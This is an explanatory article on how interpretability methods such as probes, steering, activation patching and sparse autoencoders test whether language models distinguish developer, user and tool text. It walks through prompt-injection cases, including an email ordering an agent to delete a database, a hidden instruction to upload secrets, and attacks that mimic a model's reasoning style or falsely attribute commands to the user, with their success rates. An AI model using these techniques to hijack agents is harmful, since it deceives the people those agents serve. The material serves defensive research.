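# Steering Vectors, Activation Patching and Sparse Autoencoders as Tools for Separating Input Sources Inside Language Models

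## How text from different sources reaches a language model, and how its internal states are studied

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is to follow. Chat assistants repeat this step, adding one fragment at a time. Agents, which are assistants that can also operate tools such as a mail client or a database, work the same way. The input text usually has several authors. A company writes standing instructions, a user types a request, strangers write the emails and web pages that the agent opens, and the model itself produces the earlier replies. The model receives all of this text as one sequence, but it should follow some parts as instructions and use the others only as information.

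The source of a piece of text may be the developer, the user, a tool or document, or the model itself. The text has authority if the model should follow instructions in it during the current task. Developers can test whether a model respects these differences by observing its behavior. Interpretability researchers study the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. They test whether these numbers contain information about the source of each piece of text, and whether changing them changes which text the model obeys.

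The running example is a small firm's agent with access to staff email and the customer database. An employee asks the agent to summarise a supplier's latest email. Most of the email is about a delivery date, but one sentence is an instruction to any reader to delete the customer database.

### One sequence of tokens

Software first cuts all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the published input format for the company's gpt-oss models, each message starts with a special token and a header that names a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). A second special token marks the start of the content, and a third ends the message. These three tokens and the role name make up the role tag. The special tokens also have numbers in the vocabulary, such as 200006 for the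 one that opens a message and 200007 for the one that closes it.

For the email agent, the sequence begins with a system message giving the date and some settings, then a developer message with the firm's instructions and a list of tools, then the employee's request. The model then writes that it needs to open the email, in text that comes under the assistant role and is labelled as reasoning. Next it generates a call to the mail tool and a special token that makes the software stop the model and run the tool. The software puts the email into a new message with the tool's name in its header, appends that message to the sequence and restarts the model. The sentence about the database is now a few hundred tokens after the firm's instructions but only a few tokens after the model's own reasoning.

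Role tags began as a formatting trick around 2020, when people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing it, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recount in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*. With ChatGPT, software began inserting the tags. Developers later added separate roles for tool results and reasoning. Users of a hosted service normally cannot forge these tags, because the provider cleans its input so that a tag typed by hand reaches the model as several ordinary tokens instead of the special tag token.

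Even a genuine tag does not reliably identify who wrote the text. If the employee pastes the supplier's email into the chat, the supplier's words arrive under the user role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, notes that developers may also submit "assistant" messages that the model never generated. A text's channel is the route by which it arrives, such as a chat message, a tool output or a stored memory. The tag usually follows the channel, which is only a rough guide to the author.

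### The instruction hierarchy and prompt injection

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were vulnerable because they gave text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs. Under this scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a sales bot to speak Spanish. Otherwise, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

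The *Model Spec* has more levels of authority and a more exact procedure. Its fixed rules rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, earlier assistant messages and quoted text have no authority by default. To work out which instructions apply, the model should collect those in unquoted system, developer and user text. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes. The model should not collect the supplier's sentence as an instruction. It should treat the sentence as a fact about the email, which a good summary might well mention.

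A higher-ranked role can also pass authority to a lower one. If the employee had written "do whatever the supplier asks", the email would have gained some authority, though OpenAI still wants the model to check before taking a step that could do serious damage. The ranking of roles is therefore only a default. How the model should treat a sentence in a tool message can depend on what the user said earlier, which makes authority harder to look for inside a model than source.

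Developers train models to follow the hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on conflicting instructions, using the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked text as the correct one. For the email agent, that would be the summary it would have written without the deletion order. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning on simple conflicts that a short script could grade. After retraining, GPT-5 Mini's score on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

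Prompt injection is text from a low-authority source that gets the model to follow it as an instruction. It is direct when the user of an application supplies it, and indirect when it arrives through a document or a tool output, as in the supplier's email. Training lowers the risk without removing its cause. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers, and no hard boundary in the architecture separates them (Gupta and Tembey, 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*).

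They also distinguish whether an injection is present from whether it succeeds. The supplier's email contains an injection whatever the agent does with it, but the attack succeeds only if the agent visibly follows the injected instruction. If the agent instead quotes the instruction, warns about it or refuses it, the attack counts as a failure.

### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that belongs to a token is its residual stream: every layer reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with details such as position left out, one layer does this to the vector xᵢ of the i-th token:

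x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first step, attention, gathers information from the i-th token and those before it. The second step, a small network called the MLP, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Attention lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The employee's request comes before the email, so the email cannot alter the request's vectors, but the email's vectors can take up information from the request and the tags. The standard design also sets aside no part of a vector to record the source, so the word "delete" enters the first layer as the same vector whether the employee or the supplier wrote it. If the two vectors differ in later layers, it is because attention has added information from the context, which includes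 the wording of the text as well as the tag.

Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 131 million numbers. Reading or changing these vectors requires the model's weights, so most of this research uses openly released models. Below, h stands for the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer, which researchers also call an activation.

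### Reading an activation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from h. With two classes, say user text and tool text, it has the form

P(user | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where the researcher fits the weights w and the number b on labelled examples, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. With five roles the probe gives five probabilities that add up to one. What it learns depends on the examples. In ordinary conversations user text carries user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe could score well by picking up the phrasing alone. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell avoided this by wrapping identical passages of web text in each of the five role tags in turn, so that only the tag could tell the classes apart.

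A cheaper way to find a direction is to subtract averages:

v = (mean of h over group A) − (mean of h over group B)

Researchers call this a difference-of-means vector. Arditi and colleagues computed one from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues paired each request with a copy that included an extra instruction, such as a required output format. Because the two versions differ only in that instruction, most of what the requests themselves contribute cancels out.

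Sparse autoencoders do not start from a chosen contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give the two steps, encoding and decoding, as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z is much longer than h, with around 65,000 entries in the smallest of their autoencoders, but σ and the training keep nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Because the copy ĥ is never perfect, researchers who edit a feature and put the result back into the model usually add the difference, h − ĥ, as well. Assogba and colleagues note that adding fixed amounts to chosen features in this way is equivalent to adding one vector to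 h, so this kind of feature editing is steering with a vector built from feature directions.

### Changing an activation

A successful probe shows that h contains information, but not that the model uses it. Containing the information is only one of several senses in which a model might separate sources. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change h during a run and observe the output.

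Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the activation in the direction of v, and a negative α pushes it the opposite way. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer, chat models began to refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga. The size of the push matters as much as its direction, but α alone does not show it because activation lengths vary across layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical activation length at that layer. In their format experiments, Stolfo and colleagues instead choose α separately for each activation, so that the activation moves to the average position along v of inputs that contain the instruction.

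Directional ablation removes a direction altogether. With u = v/‖v‖, the same direction scaled to length one,

h′ = h − (u·h) u

The number u·h is the activation's position along u, which the subtraction sets to zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses both operations, adding a direction and projecting it out, but treats the results as a test of whether the direction is relevant, not as proof that it is the cause. Other ablations switch off whole model components by setting their output to zero or to an average.

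Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of some component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of that component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where a landmark stands. For the email agent, the deletion order might be in the employee's own message in the first run and in the email in the second.

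Patching the whole state carries over everything that differs between the two runs. A narrower version carries over only the position along one direction:

h′ = h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B) u

where h_A comes from the stored run and h_B from the current one. The narrow version has a trap of its own. Makelov and colleagues proved that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model does not normally use that direction, because the patch can switch on a pathway that ordinarily lies idle.

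Circuit breaking means cutting chosen internal pathways, or training a model so that chosen internal states are diverted, in order to stop a behaviour.

### The same activation under each operation

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the operations differ. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for text in user messages and (1, 1) for text in tool messages. The difference of means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along u. A probe with w = u and b = −3.9 has its dividing line halfway between them.

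In the first run, one token of the deletion order has the activation h = (2, 1). Its position along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, near the tool average. In a second run, the employee types the same order, and the same token has the activation (2, 6), which puts it at position 6 along u.

| Operation | Resulting activation | Position along u | Probe's P(user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.13 |
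| Steering by 3u | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 0.75 |
| Ablating u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Patching along u from the second run | (4.4, 4.2) | 6 | 0.89 |
| Patching the whole state from the second run | (2, 6) | 6 | 0.89 |

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so a token already at 6 would go to 9. Patching along u from this second run would leave that token at 6, and ablation would set it to 0 like all the others. Because 0 is below even the tool average, ablation makes the token look more like tool text. Setting the token to the midpoint, 3.9, would better erase the distinction. The two patches get the same probe score but produce different vectors, so a later layer that reads some other direction could respond to one and not the other.

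### Scores and controls

Most detection studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector gives two injected emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four injected-clean pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

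Measured detection performance also depends on which cases count as positive. Gupta and Tembey tested five internal signals on 2,000 injections and 1,000 clean prompts, and on a Qwen model the overall AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.836. When they split the attacks by outcome, a method that measures how far attention drifts from the user's instruction reached 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on failed ones. A probe trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones was weaker on successful attacks, with 0.637 compared with 0.898 on failed ones, a difference that its overall AUROC would not show.

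Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a secrets file. They ran 100 attacks on each model and counted an upload as a success. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts on the smallest gpt-oss model and in 0–2% on the others. These rates depend on the attacks used as well as on the model. According to Ye and colleagues, people who rewrote their attacks until one worked achieved success rates close to 100% against leading models of late 2025, even though these models scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks.

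Steering experiments also need a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector changes the output as much as the steering vector does, the effect comes from the disturbance and not from what the steering direction represents. In the example above, the vector (0.8, −0.6) has length one and is at a right angle to u. Adding three times that vector moves h as far as steering did, to (4.4, −0.8), but leaves its position along u at 2. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at a right angle to the steering vector. The cosine between them, a measure of overlap that runs from −1 to 1, is typically about 0.016 in size.

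Adding a random direction to a model's activations can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's story continuations and found that a random direction moved the measured outcome by −6.58 percentage points at one strength and by −7.81 at double that strength. The direction under test had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, it differed from the random one by +23.70 points when added and by −17.78 when subtracted. Without the random direction as a control, some of the shift caused by disturbing the activations would have been counted as steering.

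One random vector is a small sample. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors as controls, each matched in length to the steering vector and held fixed across prompts. The steering vectors far outperformed them in the original answer format, with an average standardised effect of 4.94, but the average effect was about zero when the answers were reversed. A direction can therefore easily outperform random vectors even when its effect comes from the form of the answer.

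Raj adds two stricter controls. The first is a vector computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled, which rules out the possibility that any difference of averages from that data would work. The second is a direction that disturbs the model's unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does, since two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts. The real steering vectors clearly outperformed all three kinds of control across four models, but they could also lower accuracy on general tests. Raj picked steering strengths meant to keep that drop to one percentage point or less, but on fresh data only 37.5% of them still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

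## What it means to separate sources

Researchers use "separating sources" to mean four different properties, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Suppose an employee is allowed to order the deletion of the customer database but a supplier is not.

Separation is *behavioural* if the output respects the source over a stated set of test prompts, so that the agent carries out the order when the employee gives it and ignores it when it arrives in the email. It is *readable* if a probe can recover the source of new texts from the model's activations when the wording is the same for every source. It is *causal* if changing only the representation of the source changes the output in the expected way. Shifting the activations of the email's tokens to where those of user text lie should make the agent more likely to obey the email, and shifting those of the employee's tokens the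 other way should make it less likely to obey the employee. Separation is *enforced* if the design guarantees that the output respects the source for every possible input.

An agent can have behavioural separation without readable separation. If a filter strips every command out of incoming emails before the model reads them, the output respects the source even if the model cannot tell an email from a chat message. An agent that ignores all orders to delete data, whoever gives them, gets a perfect score on any test that puts such orders only in emails. Testing the same orders in chat messages would show that it ignores them there too. If the output differs when the same words appear in an email and in a chat message, the model's activations must differ somewhere too, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe at one layer can detect.

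A separation that can be read from a model's activations may not control its output. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a related example from Llama 3.1 8B. When system and user instructions conflicted, the model usually followed the user, and its residual stream linearly encoded which side would win. Steering with an average of directions fitted to each conflict separately raised compliance with the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. Directions chosen mainly because they separated the pooled examples well gave no comparable control over the output. Encoding the winner of a conflict is not quite the same as encoding the source of each instruction, and the steering test covered one model and four conflicts.

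Causal separation gives no guarantee either. Even if steering works on every prompt in an experiment, a newly worded email could still push its own tokens towards the user side, because wording affects the same activations. A guarantee has to rest on something the text cannot change. If the software removes the deletion tool whenever the agent opens outside mail, the agent cannot follow the supplier's order to delete the database, although the order could still distort the summary. This works even if the model cannot tell sources apart, so the four terms are not stages that each depend on the one before.

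### Source, channel, role and authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* defines a message's role as the field that specifies its source. But it uses the user role for both end users' input and miscellaneous other data, so one role covers several sources even by the official definition.

Sources also differ in authority. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests should count. On that view, the email agent should deal fairly with the supplier without taking orders from it.

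The four notions come apart in ordinary use. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's default rules.

| Text | Source | Channel | Role tag | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command that the employee quotes for translation | The employee, or whoever wrote it first | Chat | User | None |
| A file that the employee tells the agent to follow | The file's author | Tool output | Tool | Some, on loan from the employee |
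| A web page that the employee pastes into the chat | The page's author | Chat | User | None |
| A note by the developer that the agent retrieves | The developer | Tool output | Tool | None, unless a higher message grants it |

In the translation case, the employee may have typed both the request and the quoted command. A probe that identified the writer perfectly would give the same answer for both, but the agent should obey only the request. The agent can't discard the command, because it has to understand the command to translate it. In a similar example from OpenAI, a spam filter reads a blog comment containing a line that tells language models the comment is not spam. The filter should still classify the comment as spam.

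When the employee says "follow the instructions in this file", they give authority to a text whose author they may not know. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user tells the assistant to follow an internal wiki page, but the page includes directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights, so the assistant should stop and ask. Users can also delegate without saying so. For example, a coding assistant should normally follow the README file of the project it works on. OpenAI wants the model to weigh how relevant an instruction is, how much harm it could do and where the file was. An instruction file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder.

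The pasted web page is harder, because no tag marks where the employee's words stop. The *Model Spec* asks the model to infer the boundary and treat the text after it as quoted. A model that relied only on role tags would follow instructions in the page as if the employee had written them. Ye and colleagues built their role probes to find out whether models go by the tag or by the writing style. The developer ranks above the user, but the agent can't be sure the developer wrote the note, because other people may be able to edit the store that holds it. A developer who wants the agent to obey such notes has to say so in the developer message.

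Knowing the source of a text is not always enough to decide whether to follow it. In one example, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences in the developer message and tells the assistant to use them only for style. The customer has asked for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for free shipping on request. According to OpenAI, the assistant should add the line and refuse the free shipping. Both requests have the same source, channel and role tag, so the assistant can distinguish them only by the developer's instruction about style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on untrusted text in the Spec's August 2026 revision.

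### The separation score

The best-known behavioural measure comes from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x an extra question that could go in either input. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

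where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and E averages over examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero. The formula has no direction, though: a perverse model that followed only the questions in its data would also score high.

Nobody can compute D over all possible outputs, so Zverev and colleagues add a question to each task and check the output for a single word that shows the model answered it. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the extra question is what a group of crows is called, so the word is "murder". The practical score uses only the examples in which the word appears when the question is in the instructions. It is the share of those examples in which the word does not appear when the question is in the data. Utility is the share of all examples in which the model answers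 the question when it is in the instructions.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 examples and answers 160 of the questions when they are placed among the instructions. When the same questions are placed in the data, it answers 120 of those 160. Its separation score is 40/160, or 25%, and its utility is 160/200, or 80%. A model that answered only 20 questions among the instructions, and none of those 20 in the data, would have a perfect separation score but a utility of 10%.

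Zverev and colleagues found that second pattern in 2024 when they ran nine models on 9,160 examples, with the system message as the instruction input and the user message as the data input. Gemma 2B had the highest score, 73.2%, but a utility of only 36.7%. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and Phi-3-mini 13.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2 7B ended with a score of 93.3% and a utility of 16.5%.

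The low scores overstate the failure. Under the instruction hierarchy, a model does nothing wrong by answering a question about crows in a user message. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that the user message is only a stand-in for data. When they added a prompt telling the model to treat the user's text purely as data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to generate the examples. Llama 3 8B reached only 49.8%, which is better evidence of a real failure. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the distinction between instructions and data into the architecture, still uses this score as its main measure.

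### Conflicts between system and user

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used pairs of instructions that no answer can satisfy together. For example, the system message might demand at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs, each in both orders, to make 1,200 prompts. A script checked which instruction each answer satisfied.

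Given one instruction at a time, the six models from 2024 complied in 74.8–90.8% of cases. When instructions conflicted, their average rate of following only the system message ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Each conflicting pair was tested in both orders, so a model that ignored the source and always wrote in lowercase would still follow the system message in half the conflicts over capital letters. All six models tended to write in lowercase and to give answers of more than ten sentences, whichever message asked for them.

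A rate near 10% can also occur when the placement of an instruction affects the output in the reverse of the intended order. In the language conflicts, Qwen always wrote in the language the user asked for. But the user message also comes last and contains the task, and either fact could produce this result in a model that had learned nothing about roles. When the two constraints were labelled in the text and the user message stated which should take priority, Llama 3.1 70B's rate rose from 14.2% to 79.7%. The model could apply a ranking that was spelled out, but it rarely followed the intended ranking when it had only the role tags. In the version published in 2026, Geng and colleagues add that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus swayed models more than the system and user roles did.

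Later models do better, as far as results from different tests can be compared. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) reports average compliance of 84.6% when system and user instructions conflict and 69.6% when a tool output contradicts the user. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than injected instructions to change an answer's language or facts. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) scores GPT-4o at 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%, but its 596 prompts cover the whole *Model Spec*, including honesty and style, and exclude adversarial cases. Progress is also uneven. Among the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the channel made no difference.

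### Shortcuts that look like roles

A model can score well on a source-separation test for reasons other than separating sources. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction-hierarchy training of Wallace and colleagues. They then told the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user message or in the system message. When this override was in the user message, the fine-tuned model refused the user's request 99.8% of the time and the original model refused 100% of the time. When it was in the system message, the fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time and the original 74%. Training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, and a test with overrides only in user messages would have missed this.

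Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to study roles separately from attack wording. In each example, the system message set a task and the user message could be read as either data or a request. One task was to classify questions, so the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". They tested the trained model on attacks collected from online games, in which the system message told the model to guard a password.

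The model improved, but it had learned to recognise types of task. Its outputs hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but the model then gave priority to whatever was nearest the start of the prompt. Placing a general sentence or two before the password instruction cut the model's success rate against one type of attack from 100% to below 50%. To rule out the meaning of those sentences as the cause, the researchers inserted empty tokens instead, or changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. Both changes had a similar effect, which grew as the instruction moved further from the start.

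Their remedy adds a gap d of 256 or 512 between the position numbers of the system and user messages. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1. The order within each message stays the same. The table gives the share of attacks that Llama resisted.

| Attack set | Before training | First data | First data with gap | Data with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
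| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

On these attacks, swapped examples helped at least as much as the gap. The evidence for the gap comes from the tests with inserted sentences, where models trained on both consistently beat models trained on the swapped examples alone. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time never ends, and that a stronger signal on every token is better. The software controls this signal completely, because an attacker cannot type a position number. But the model's response to the signal still depends on training, so the method does not enforce separation.

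### Misperception or disobedience

Suppose the email agent obeys 30% of the orders it finds in emails and every order from the employee. Let m be the share of email orders that the model internally represents as user text, a the rate at which it obeys text it represents that way, and b the rate at which it obeys text it represents as tool output. Then

attack success rate = m·a + (1 − m)·b

With a = 1, two different models could produce the 30%. One mistakes 30% of email orders for the employee's and never obeys an order it recognizes as coming from an email (m = 0.3, b = 0). The other always represents the source correctly but obeys 30% of email orders anyway (m = 0, b = 0.3). More test prompts would make the 30% more precise but would not distinguish the two models. The first needs clearer marking of the source, while the second needs training to respect the ranking. For a related reason,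 Wang and colleagues used only tasks in which all user text counts as data. Where users may also give instructions, a failure could mean that the model confused the roles or that it never noticed the conflict.

Asking the model does not solve this problem, because its answer is another output. Geng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B mentioned the conflict unprompted in 20.3% of its answers. In those answers, it followed the user 37.7% of the time and the system message 30.7%. A model can notice that two instructions clash without registering which of them came from the system message, so even these cases may not have been knowing disobedience. Estimating m requires measuring the source from the activations, before the model decides whether to obey.

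## Whether models track the role tag or the writing style

To measure how a model represents the source of a text, Ye and colleagues built role probes, linear probes that give each token a probability for each of five roles. These probabilities include a user score, a tool score and a reasoning score (for the model's own chain of thought), which they call Userness, Toolness and CoTness. In the four open models they tested, the scores depended far more on how a text was written than on the tag around it.

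### Training a probe on tags alone

In ordinary chat logs, role tag and writing style are correlated, so a probe trained on those logs may respond to either. If the probe gave the supplier's deletion order a high user score, the reason might be that the model represents the order as user text, or only that the order is phrased like a request.

Ye and colleagues therefore used the same neutral web text for every role, with 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens for each model. They left out the activations of the tag tokens because those would have revealed the role.

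A probe could also have identified the role from a token's position. In many models the final answer follows a block of reasoning inside the same message, so assistant text comes later in the sequence. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in that block and discarded its activations. For the other roles, they put matching filler at the start of the sequence. They fitted a separate probe at each layer and by default reported results from the middle of the model.

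They accepted a probe only if it accurately identified tags on new web text and also identified roles in real conversations with correct tags. Passing the first check means that a probe can tell the tags apart inside these models, at least for neutral text. The second check could favour probes that pick up style, because tag and style agree in real conversations, so a probe that responds to both may pass more easily than one that responds only to the tag.

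### One conversation with three sets of tags

The first tests used a two-turn conversation about growing tomatoes, including the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote before each reply. Ye and colleagues ran it through the same model with its correct tags, then with no tags, then with everything inside user tags. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

| Tags | Reasoning text, reasoning score | User text, user score | Assistant text, assistant score |
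|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

With correct tags, user and assistant text had reasoning scores of only 3% and 5%, so the probe did distinguish the roles. The scores barely changed when the tags were removed, even though the tags were the only difference between the classes in the probe's training data. In the third test, where the tags marked the reasoning as user text, the reasoning's user score was 2%.

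Something other than the tag must produce these scores, but not necessarily the wording alone. Ye, commenting online as charlescye, confirmed that the model processed the full conversation in a single pass, so each token's activation could draw on everything before it. Even without tags, notes between a question and an answer are where reasoning would normally appear. The choice of model also matters. Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text were linearly separable in every model they tested, but reasoning was separable in fewer of them. In gpt-oss-20b, all the roles separated unusually well.

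### User-style text in tool tags

A larger test by Ye and colleagues is closer to the email agent's case. They sampled 200 conversations from two public collections and had each model write new assistant replies, so the assistant text was in that model's own style. They measured the human-written messages twice, first in user tags and then with the whole conversation in tool tags.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
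|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text in tool tags had a user score of 76% to 88%. If the tag had determined the scores, the user score would have been near zero and the tool score near 100%. Assistant-style text in tool tags had an even higher assistant score, 85% to 98%. The pattern held from early layers to late ones.

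The tag still had an effect, which percentages near 100 understate. A score of 99.7% corresponds to odds of about 330 to 1 and a score of 87.6% to about 7 to 1, so the tool tags cut the odds by a factor of nearly 50 on gpt-oss-20b. On gpt-oss-120b the factor was only 1.3. The conversion is rough because the scores are averages over many tokens, but the result counts against the paper's statement that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space". The evidence is also limited to four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and to linear probes, which can detect roles only if the model represents them along straight directions.

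### Changing the style and keeping the argument

Different kinds of text differ in more than style, so Ye and colleagues also rewrote texts while trying to preserve their content. They started with attack texts that imitate the model's reasoning style and placed them in user messages alongside 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without these texts, the six models they attacked complied with 0–4% of the requests. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

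Another language model then rewrote each imitation in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument, and average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues also changed one aspect of style at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

| Change to the attack text | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One frequent phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five frequent phrases | 60% | 42% |
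| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The score and the success rate fall in almost the same order. Replacing a single phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, a drop that a weaker argument can't easily explain. A full rewrite is harder to interpret because it changes many things at once, as charlescye concedes.

### Probe scores and attack success

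Ye and colleagues sorted all 626 attempts, original and rewritten, by the reasoning score of the attack text, measured before the model generated anything. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest-scoring group.

That curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools two kinds of text that differ in both score and success rate. Suppose 85% of the imitations and 10% of the rewrites succeeded, and the score was unrelated to success within each kind. Sorting all the attempts by score would still put mostly rewrites at the bottom and imitations at the top, so success would climb from about 10% to about 85%. Owain Mogford, a security tester who replicated the main results on gpt-oss-20b, reports that the score's predictive power collapsed once style was held fixed. Ye's explanation is that the score varies too little within one style.

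The agent experiment avoids much of this problem by keeping the command the same. Ye and colleagues placed 212 different short frames around one instruction to upload a secrets file. Some frames included a plain statement of who had written the text, some resembled the message formats of other models, and 30 controls gave no sign of a role. They hid the framed command in one of ten web pages that a gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise, and ran 1,000 attempts. They measured the user score only on the tokens of the command, not the frame. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

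Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A plain-text claim about the source therefore shifted the activations of the command that followed it. The user score also predicted success in a regression that included the declared role, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. By that estimate, among frames that declare the same role, a user score ten percentage points higher multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

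If the user score perfectly measured how the model represents the source, these results would imply that the model obeys text it represents as tool output about 2% of the time (b) and text it represents as user text at least 70% of the time (a). Most failures would then happen because the model mistook tool output for user text, not because it obeyed text it represented as tool output. But the frames also differed in formatting and in how much they set the command apart from the page, and either difference might affect obedience directly. Steering experiments could test whether the represented role causes the obedience.

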